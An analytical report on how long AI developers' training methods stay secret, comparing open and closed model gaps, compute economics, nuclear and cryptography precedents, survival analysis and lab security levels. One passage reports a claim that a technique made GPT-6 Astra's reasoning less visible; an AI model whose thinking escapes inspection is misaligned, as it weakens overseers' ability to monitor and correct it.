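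Finally, the study leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data don't record how much compute they use while answering. Mertens and colleagues report that including them lowers the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, though scale remains the largest factor. The omission matters because reasoning was the most valuable secret of the period, and DeepSeek added it to V3 with very little extra compute.

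### Why both sides can cite the study

Mertens and colleagues estimate that training compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier, and they conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. This supports the view that secrets matter little. But the researchers also find differences in efficiency between developers and suggest that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume, which supports the case for secrecy.

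Both readings are fair, because the share that compute explains depends on how much the developers differ in compute. The models near the top of the sample used 1,321 times as much compute as those near the bottom, so compute was bound to explain a lot. It would explain much less among companies with similar numbers of chips.

The regression is also poorly suited to measuring the temporary lead that secrecy usually provides, because it gives each company one developer effect for the whole two and a half years. If OpenAI had used a method for a year before everyone else found it, the regression would count most of the method's value as shared progress, and some of OpenAI's advantage from that year would end up in the remainder. The 7.5-fold gain includes every method that became common by the end, whether its inventor published it, it leaked, or others rediscovered it.

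### How far open models are behind

A simpler way to measure a lead is by how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated that this gap averaged four months between January and late May 2026, up slightly from the three months it found in October 2025. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. This test was generous to open models, because one counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

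Government testers have found similar or longer gaps. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on these tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from short tasks and the 7-month figure from long simulated attacks on a company network. AISI warns against applying either figure to other abilities.

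The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this open model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In April, CAISI had judged DeepSeek-V4-Pro to be about eight months behind. Later entries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* report a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in September and six to seven months on cyber tasks in October.

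The apparent size of a lead can depend more on the choice of test than on the month it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text on Arena, an AI evaluator, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi couldn't take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20.

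Public benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of open models. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that Z.ai couldn't have prepared for. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best ones, so the real gap may be longer than any of these figures.

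### A gap in ability is not a delay in learning a method

An open model can be months behind even if its developer knows every method the leader uses, because the developer has fewer chips. A developer can also come close to a leading model with much less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and Epoch AI's index puts the two within each other's margins of error (148 and 150). Epoch AI estimates that Kimi used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Moonshot's methods may have been better than OpenAI's of the previous summer, or it may have gained a good deal from distillation. We therefore can't infer from the time between the two releases that Moonshot was six months behind in technique.

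The two delays can also differ for the same model. DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about four months of o1-preview's release. But according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, DeepSeek's R1 still hadn't caught up on WeirdML, a test of programming for unusual machine-learning problems, even though it was the first really capable open reasoning model on that test.

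Some gaps shrink only because test scores have a ceiling. In the regression above, a model with ten times the compute scores 69% when its rival scores 50%, a gap of 19 points. When the rival reaches 95%, the same tenfold advantage gives the leader 97.7%, a gap of less than three points. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens on any measure with a ceiling, even if the leader's investment grows exponentially and the follower's stays fixed. On a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete, the leader may stay ahead forever. The right measure depends on what the customer needs. A customer who wants routine work done correctly may soon find the two models equally good, while one who wants ever longer projects done will keep paying for the leader.

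### What a delay is worth

If better methods multiply effective compute by *g* each year, a developer that is *L* months ahead on methods has an advantage of

*g^(L/12)*

The result depends heavily on *g*. Aschenbrenner and the RAND researchers both put it at about 3. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain over about 20 months, measured between the midpoints of the first and last periods, which is equivalent to 3.5-fold a year. The standard error of the period effect gives a range of roughly 2 to 5 for the annual figure. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, they estimated an 11-fold gain, or 4.4-fold a year. Their figures for the larger models alone imply about 11-fold a year, but with a range from 2 to more than 50.

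In the main regression, all of the shared progress behind these averages came between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. That could be chance, or it could reflect the missing reasoning models, which many developers were focusing on by then.

The table uses rates of 3, 6 and 16. The two faster rates are assumptions, one on each side of the uncertain estimate for large models, included to show how much the answer could change. The last column gives the lead in methods that would make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

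| Yearly gain from methods | 4 months ahead | 7 months | 14 months | 24 months | Lead worth ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 9 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 36 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 2.5 | 5.0 | 25 | 256 | 10 months |

DeepSeek's delay after o1-preview was four months, the same as Epoch AI's gap for open models. Even at the fastest rate, a four-month lead in methods is worth much less than the tenfold difference in compute between Anthropic and its smaller Chinese rivals. Between two companies with equal compute, though, the same lead is equivalent to having 40% to 150% more chips. If OpenAI had the method for reasoning models by November 2023, the delay for those models was 14 months. At the fastest rate, a lead that long outweighs a tenfold difference in compute.

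The formula assumes that the follower is equally late on everything. A real rival usually knows most methods and lacks a few, so its disadvantage is the product of the multipliers it is missing, provided that the methods don't overlap. DeepMind's compute-optimal scaling law cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 about threefold. A rival without it was at a threefold disadvantage, not 1.4-fold, from the first day until it learned the law. Keeping a single method secret for longer prolongs the advantage but doesn't increase it.

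For a single method with multiplier *m*, the extra cost to a rival that wants to keep up is therefore

*(m − 1) × S × L*

where *S* is the originator's monthly spending on training and *L* is the delay in months. If *m* is 3 and the originator spends $100 million a month, a four-month delay costs the rival $800 million and a 14-month delay costs it $2.8 billion. In practice the cost comes in lumps, because developers start only a few large runs a year. A rival that learns the method just before its next run loses almost nothing, while one that learns it just after may have to sell a worse model for months.

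A method's multiplier can also depend on the size of the model. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning worked on V3 but not on its much smaller models, so it would not have helped a developer that could train only small ones. Mertens and colleagues looked for a general pattern of this kind by letting the effect of compute vary over time. Compute seemed to have a slightly larger effect in later periods, as it would if new methods helped large models most, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

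The benefit of some methods can hardly be expressed as a multiple of compute. If a year of progress in methods is worth 3 times the compute, the ten months for which OpenAI reportedly kept o1 secret would be worth 2.5 times. But nobody has shown that training GPT-4o in the old way with 2.5 times the compute, or even 100 times, would have made it as good as o1 at mathematics.

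## Nuclear, cryptographic and industrial precedents

OpenAI had its reasoning method to itself for about ten months before it released o1. According to Aschenbrenner, AI laboratories at the time had the security of startups. Governments have protected technical secrets much more strictly. The designers of the first atomic bombs lived on a guarded mesa in New Mexico, and government codebreakers who talk can go to prison. How long those secrets lasted gives some idea of how long better security could keep AI methods secret, though the rivals who sought them also faced obstacles unrelated to secrecy.

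### Five countries and their first tests

A fission bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction that splits uranium or plutonium nuclei. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, built two types. One worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another. The other used explosives to squeeze a plutonium core from every side, a method called implosion that proved much harder to get right. The starting years in the table come from Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a book of essays on how technology develops.

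| Country | Program began | First test | Years from start to test | Years after the first American test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | July 16, 1945 | 3 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | August 29, 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | October 3, 1952 | 5 | 7 |
| France | 1955 | February 13, 1960 | 5 | 15 |
| China | about 1955 | October 16, 1964 | 9 | 19 |

The last column overstates how long the secret lasted, because France and China started full programs only about ten years after the American test. The four later countries each took between four and nine years from the start of their own programs, which was longer than the Americans took, even though the Americans had to invent the bomb.

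The Soviet Union had the design of the American plutonium bomb before the Americans had tested it. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and a sketch with measurements, according to MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided to copy the bomb because that was safer than using his team's own design. An official questioned why he needed the 70 people he asked for, but he ended up needing many times that number. His scientists repeated the American calculations and experiments while the country built an industry to produce the plutonium. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information hadn't substantially reduced the experimental work.

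The Americans also published some of the information themselves. The Smyth Report, an official history released in August 1945, explained the principle of the gun design and described in general terms how to produce the uranium and plutonium for a bomb. It left out implosion but disclosed that the project had produced both materials, which saved later programs money because they could safely concentrate on one. The Soviet team gave plutonium priority over uranium separation.

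The bombing of Hiroshima made public the most useful fact about the atomic bomb, which was that it worked. Until then, the German and Soviet governments had not thought a bomb feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. Afterward Stalin turned a modest research effort into a top priority. Britain's 1952 test weakened the French belief that only a superpower could manage such a program. OpenAI's announcement of o1 probably had a similar effect on DeepSeek. DeepSeek could act on the news faster because it already had chips and was about to finish a strong pretrained model, while the Soviet Union in 1945 had almost everything still to build and needed years to produce a bomb.

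### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 Livermore, the second American nuclear weapons laboratory, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources. The laboratory wanted to learn how far a country could get without secret information. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. None of the three had designed weapons before. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might get the bomb next.

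According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the physicists could consult the laboratory's experts only in writing, so that the experts' facial expressions wouldn't reveal whether they were on the right track. The experts acted as the support staff of an imaginary country, supplying the results of experiments and some calculations. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) puts the total effort at three person-years over about two and a half years. The physicists could have finished a gun-type uranium bomb much sooner, but they found implosion a more appealing problem. They believed their plutonium design would work without being tested first.

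The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment*, doubts that anyone has shown the physicists were right. Censors removed most of the evaluation, but the surviving sentences show that Livermore's calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures and that two reviewers thought their confidence in the bomb's power unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most. He notes that American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had calibrated their equations against a huge number of test explosions.

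Documents that the National Security Archive has since published provide stronger evidence that the design would have worked. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, told officials that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice called the design workable. Dobson remembered Frank telling him that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". These accounts all come from people who worked for the laboratory that ran the experiment or got their information from it, but Frank had seen the classified results. The bomb would probably have exploded, though its yield remains unclear.

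Even a perfect design would have been only a small part of building a bomb. Livermore estimated that an Nth country would need about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants to make plutonium, and another $10 million a year to run them. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, the physicists also knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research on shock waves, explosives and reactors. That research had gradually filled in much of what the government was hiding, as public research later did for DeepSeek.

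Frank told his audiences that many people after the war believed the atomic secret would fit on a few pieces of paper, while most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on. Amodei's "secrets that are a few lines of code" may be closer to what the public imagined in 1945, because copied code does the same thing on a rival's computer, while a drawing of an explosive lens is useless without people who can cast one.

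### Skills that don't fit on paper

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb designers depend on tacit knowledge, so a country that obtains the documents still has to reinvent much of the work. They think that if everyone stopped building nuclear weapons for two generations, the remaining documents wouldn't be enough to start again easily.

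Part of their evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, most of whom worked on engineering that proved harder than anyone had expected. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that Oppenheimer's guess was reasonable for a design on paper.

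MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and given up. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress the judgment they had acquired through testing. But those who favored a ban didn't dispute that this judgment mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists.

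Britain had the best chance of copying the American bomb without reinventing it. More than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and afterward they wrote a manual from memory. They knew what the bomb looked like but often not how to make its parts. For example, none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. In 1944, planners expected all British atomic research to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 it had more than 5,000, including more than 1,000 working on the weapon. The British bomb, intended as a copy of the American one, had taken longer to develop than the original.

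Some of the history also counts against the argument. The first Soviet, British, French and Chinese tests all succeeded, although only Britain had much direct contact with people who had already built a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this, and warn that the test dates can't show how long it takes to design a bomb, because each country was also learning to make its own fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for the core.

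Livermore comes closer to separating the two. When it opened in September 1952, it had access to Los Alamos's documents and to American stocks of fissile material, yet its first two bombs fizzled and it had no successful test until March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of core, which caused some of those failures. Pakistan may be a better case. American officials said that China had given it a proven design, yet it reportedly still took several years to master implosion. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, cites news reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If those reports are correct, a lack of material can't explain the delay.

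Dennis, writing in a CIA journal, concludes that a lack of know-how probably won't stop a determined country but will make its program slower, more expensive and more prone to early failures. The groups that reproduced OpenAI's human-feedback training from its papers and code had roughly the same experience.

He also explains why such delays shrink. Early users of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, relied on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories can now buy a machine instead. AI developers turn their know-how into software even faster, and a free library such as MegaBlocks can make it available to everyone at once. They can also test a change on a small model in hours, while a bomb designer might wait years for a place in the test schedule.

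Hiring experienced people is a quicker way to get know-how. The Berkeley group that invented the cyclotron, a particle accelerator, published many papers about it in the 1930s, but builders elsewhere struggled unless they had one of the group's former students. Governments tried to stop nuclear scientists from taking their skills to other countries, but AI researchers can take theirs to a rival in the same city.

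### Chips and fissile material

Control over fissile material has been the main barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, and some people hope that control over chips could similarly limit the spread of AI. In 2025 Barnett and Scher observed that training a frontier model took many thousands of advanced chips, although they warned that this could change. Large data centers, like reactors, are also hard to hide.

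But a country with half the plutonium it needs has no bomb, whereas a developer with half the chips can train for twice as long or train a smaller model. Chips are also ordinary commercial products that a company can buy or rent and reuse for the next model.

Better methods also quickly increase what developers can do with a given supply of chips. One American designer credited a single technique with most of a hundredfold improvement in the efficiency of fission weapons in the decades after 1945. If AI methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, developers get a hundredfold improvement in a little over four years. A limit on chips that keeps a rival from matching today's best model may therefore stop doing so within a few years, even if the rival gets no more chips. The limit can still keep the rival behind the newest models as long as the leader's supply keeps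 growing.

Nuclear secrets also stay valuable for longer than AI training methods. A bomb built to the 1945 design would still destroy a city, so a government can justify hiding the details for generations. Hardly anyone would pay much for the exact training method of a 2022 chatbot. The Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb even with Fuchs's help, and many AI methods would stop being useful in less time than that.

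### Two secrets with nothing to give them away

Cryptographers kept some discoveries secret for years with no scarce material to protect them. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970 James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different key secret for unlocking them. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in November 1973.

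A toy version of the system that outsiders later published uses two small prime numbers, such as 3 and 11. The recipient multiplies them and publishes the product, 33, together with an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original number. The private exponent is 7 because the product of the two exponents, 3 × 7, is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). An eavesdropper has to factor 33 to find the private exponent, which is easy here but infeasible when the primes have hundreds of digits.

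The other discovery was differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking codes. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the coded versions differ, which can reveal the key. IBM's researchers knew the technique by 1974, when they were designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and they made the cipher resistant to it. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, already knew about it. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, wrote in 1994 that the team had kept the technique secret after talking to the NSA, because publishing it would have weakened the American advantage in cryptography.

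| Secret | Known inside | Published by outsiders | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 (Ellis) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | almost 7 years |
| A practical system based on prime factors | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | about 3½ years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 (IBM) | 1990 (Biham and Shamir) | about 16 years |

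All three outside teams appear to have made their discoveries independently. They had no public demonstration, such as Hiroshima or o1, that a solution existed. GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997, so for 21 years the public believed that Diffie and Hellman had the idea first. IBM's designers had chosen certain tables of numbers in their cipher to defend against an attack that critics hadn't heard of. The cipher was public and critics wondered about the tables, but they mostly suspected a deliberate weakness.

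These are the best precedents for AI methods that leave no trace in the product, such as a better optimizer or a way of choosing training data. They also show that a secret can last for years even if it takes only a few lines to write down. A closed AI developer would find such a secret harder to keep than GCHQ did. Few academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, while thousands of people now look for ways to train models more cheaply. An AI company also wants to sell the result, and competitors can infer from a sudden drop in price or jump in quality that there is something to find, even if they can't tell what it is.

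Cryptographers learned not to depend on hidden methods. Hall and colleagues trace this to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Only the key has to stay secret, and the owner can replace it. A training method has no equivalent of a key. Once a rival has the method, its originator can rely only on other advantages, such as chips, data and staff, or find a new method.

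### How soon companies learn of one another's plans

Most companies can't post military guards or imprison people who leak secrets. In a 1985 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how quickly information reached their rivals. On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked. Rivals would therefore often have known about a two-year project before it was finished.

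The AI cases with rough dates look similar. Ten months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4, well-connected outsiders were saying it was a mixture of experts. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model about 14 months after OpenAI probably had the method. The DeepSeek case suggests that methods spread faster in AI than among Mansfield's firms, because he measured when rivals got the information, not when they had a working copy.

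Putting knowledge to use can take much longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that the most common lag between one firm's scientific paper and a citation by another firm is 3.3 years. For technology, the lag is 4.8 years, measured the same way for the same companies. Secrecy can't explain the lag for papers, because anyone could read them. Meta and DeepSeek took only about a year to use published methods. The two measures aren't equivalent, since a citation can come long after a firm starts using an idea, and the AI sample favors quick adopters. Even so, well-funded AI developers seem to use one another's research unusually fast.

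Mansfield's firms are in one way the closest match to AI companies, because they competed for customers and couldn't stop their engineers from leaving. But a manufacturer that wanted to copy a new process in 1985 might have had to build a factory. An AI developer can try a rival's idea on chips it already owns, and its engineers can start testing the rival's model the day it goes on sale.

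## Whether past delays are a guide to future ones

Every delay measured so far is for a method that eventually came out. If a laboratory found a better way to choose training data in 2022 and nobody else has it yet, that secret has already lasted longer than most in the record, but it can't be included because it has no end date. The average known delay is therefore too short. Laboratories have also changed how they work since most of these cases, in ways that could make future delays longer or shorter.

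### Secrets that haven't come out

Suppose a laboratory has ten secret methods. Rivals reproduced six of them 4, 6, 9, 12, 14 and 20 months after the laboratory first used them. The other four are still secret after 8, 15, 24 and 30 months. An outsider who knows only about the first six would put the average delay at just under 11 months. Including the time the other four have stayed secret so far raises the average to about 14 months, which is still too low because those four delays haven't ended.

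Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they deal with it by survival analysis. Each time a secret comes out, the estimated chance that a secret lasts longer than that becomes

*S_new = S_old × (1 − 1/n)*

where *n* is the number of secrets known to have lasted at least that long.

| Month in which a secret came out | Secrets known to have lasted that long | Estimated chance of lasting longer |
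|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 90% |
| 6 | 9 | 80% |
| 9 | 7 | 69% |
| 12 | 6 | 57% |
| 14 | 5 | 46% |
| 20 | 3 | 30% |

The secret that is now 8 months old counts as still kept in the first two rows and is left out of the later ones, since nobody knows whether it will last to month 9. The chance that a method is still secret falls below half at month 14, so the median delay is 14 months, compared with 10.5 months for the six cases where the delay is known. The average depends on how long the oldest secrets last, but it is at least 17 months.

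This calculation requires knowing that the four remaining secrets exist, which outsiders don't. Outsiders have data only on the six methods that have come out, and statisticians call such data right-truncated. If they know when each of the six was first used, they can correct for the fact that recent secrets have had less time to come out. But they can't work out from those six how many others have stayed secret for the whole period.

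When insiders do supply the dates, the delays can be long. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND estimate that after a developer of hacking tools finds a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, an average of 6.9 years passes before an outsider discloses it. The delay is probably far shorter for AI, because many more people are looking for better training methods than for any particular flaw, but the estimate shows how badly a list of public cases could mislead.

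### Signs of undisclosed methods

The best evidence that secret training methods exist comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Better methods and data are therefore likely causes.

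OpenAI may have secrets of this kind too. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the news site The Information claimed on September 1, 2026, that a new technique made GPT-6 Astra more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". The company investigated the leak and fired three safety researchers, who deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

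None of this shows how many secrets there are or what they are worth. A company can't be sure what its rivals know, so some of the redactions may cover methods that rivals already use.

### Tighter control of papers and staff

Google published many of the methods that other developers later used, including mixture-of-experts layers and compute-optimal scaling. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before publication, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher from that report: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

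Well-funded rivals typically take about a year to use a published method. If they learn of the method only from the paper, a six-month hold on publication could lengthen the delay to about 18 months. But some of the held papers wouldn't have helped anyone build a model. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind also blocked comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad. Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides* notes DeepMind's reply that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

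Meta has also become less open. It described Llama 3's training in detail and released the weights, but its newer Muse Spark models are closed. This deprives rivals of a source of methods. It also makes future delays harder to measure, because the Llama 3 paper is one of the main records of which outside ideas a large developer adopted.

OpenAI restricted what its staff could learn about its projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes a practice called "information tenting", in which employees can work only on projects they are cleared for. While OpenAI was developing o1, for example, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, which may have helped keep its method secret until release. The company also introduced biometric checks and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security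 amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI sped up these changes after DeepSeek released R1.

Anthropic and OpenAI now worry about outside evaluators too. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own risk staff's, but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says the measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring embedded evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Embedded evaluators could in principle keep the dated list of secrets that a survival analysis needs, but these limits would leave gaps in it.

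### What stronger protection would cost

Most of these steps are modest by the standards of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who set out five levels of protection for training methods and similar know-how. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Meant to stop | Examples of what it requires | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Two-step logins, encrypted disks, intrusion detection | Minimal |
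| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sharing only with teams that need the information, exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behavior, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Networks cut off from the internet, two-person access, shielded rooms, travel limits | Changes how the laboratory works |
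| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work | Severe, after years of preparation |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate how compartments make it harder to share information within a company, using an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how the savings from another team's secret recipe depend on the data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, the summary goes through a logged channel and sets off an alert because the two teams have never exchanged information.

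At level 4, two people have to approve the transfer, and Dr. Chen's copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators without access to the technical content pass on her question, two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it by hand to an agreed place. A spy who recruited her would learn very little, but Dr. Chen might wait days for an answer she could once have gotten in minutes.

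The RAND researchers describe these drawbacks without numbers, so any percentage is a guess. Aschenbrenner imagined that good security might slow research by 10%, in which case a laboratory would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. If security also delayed rivals by an extra four months, a rival researching at full speed would cancel that benefit in a little over three years. If security halved the laboratory's pace, the rival would need only eight months. The strictest security levels therefore make most sense for a short critical period, but a laboratory has to start preparing for them years ahead.

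Even level 5 can't stop a rival from having the same idea or working it out from a released product.

### Models that stay inside the company

Laboratories can close that second route by not releasing the product. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources on debates at the two companies about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Their main worry was safety, but keeping the models internal would also protect the methods behind them.

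Some researchers expected this a year earlier. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, and asked whether laboratories would release models that could substantially speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected laboratories to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. The abstract gives a higher count, 17 of 25, for the looser claim that companies or governments would increasingly reserve such models for internal use.

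The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors do their own research. Another was scarce compute, which came up in ten interviews. One former employee of a leading laboratory suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, so a company could gain more by using the model than by selling access to it. Reasons to doubt that companies would keep models secret included the need for revenue and investors, mentioned in ten interviews, and the difficulty of keeping secrets, mentioned in three. One participant expected companies to sell smaller models distilled from the best one.

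The interview percentages are not a reliable measure of opinion in the field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, the researchers didn't choose them at random, and Claude sorted the answers into categories. The reasons interviewees gave are more useful, but the two strongest conflict. A company that needs customers will find it hard to hide its best model for long, unless a weaker version sells well enough.

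If a developer used a method internally before releasing a model, the delay between first use and copying would be longer, even if rivals could still copy the released model within months. DeepSeek could see o1's scores and examples of its reasoning, but rivals can learn about an unreleased model only from what its owner announces. Companies do make such announcements, and competitors then know there is something to look for. According to Mills, for example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

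### When AI does more of the research

AI could shorten delays by helping rivals rediscover methods faster, but most of the evidence for how much it helps comes from the developers themselves. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But the scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is so far above 1.9 that they were probably overestimating, or else much of their work doesn't lead to better models. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028.

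The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Competitors who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have missed it.

Faster research doesn't necessarily help a rival catch up. Suppose it takes a rival 12 months to reproduce a method, nine for research and three for the training run. If AI makes everyone's research 1.9 times as fast but training runs take as long as before, the delay shrinks to less than eight months. But a leader moving 1.9 times as fast makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in almost 15 months, so the rival ends up further behind even though it learns the method sooner.

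The rival is worse off if only the leader has the AI researchers, because the delay stays at 12 months while the leader makes almost 23 months of progress. Delays are therefore more likely to shrink if companies sell access to their best research models, or if open developers build comparable ones.

Automated research also makes leaks through a laboratory's own AI tools more likely. A laboratory that gives each compartment its own restricted assistant avoids this, but the assistants then can't combine ideas from different teams.

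### Developers that publish

A secret can end for everyone when just one developer rediscovers the method and publishes it, as DeepSeek did for reasoning models. Suppose five capable developers each have a 20% chance of finding and publishing a particular method within a year. If they work independently, the chance that at least one does so is

*1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%*

If two of the five stop publishing, the chance falls to 49%. Meta's move toward closed models therefore matters, but so does the continued openness of DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Allen Institute for AI. The real chance is probably lower than these figures, because developers read the same papers and often get stuck on the same problems.
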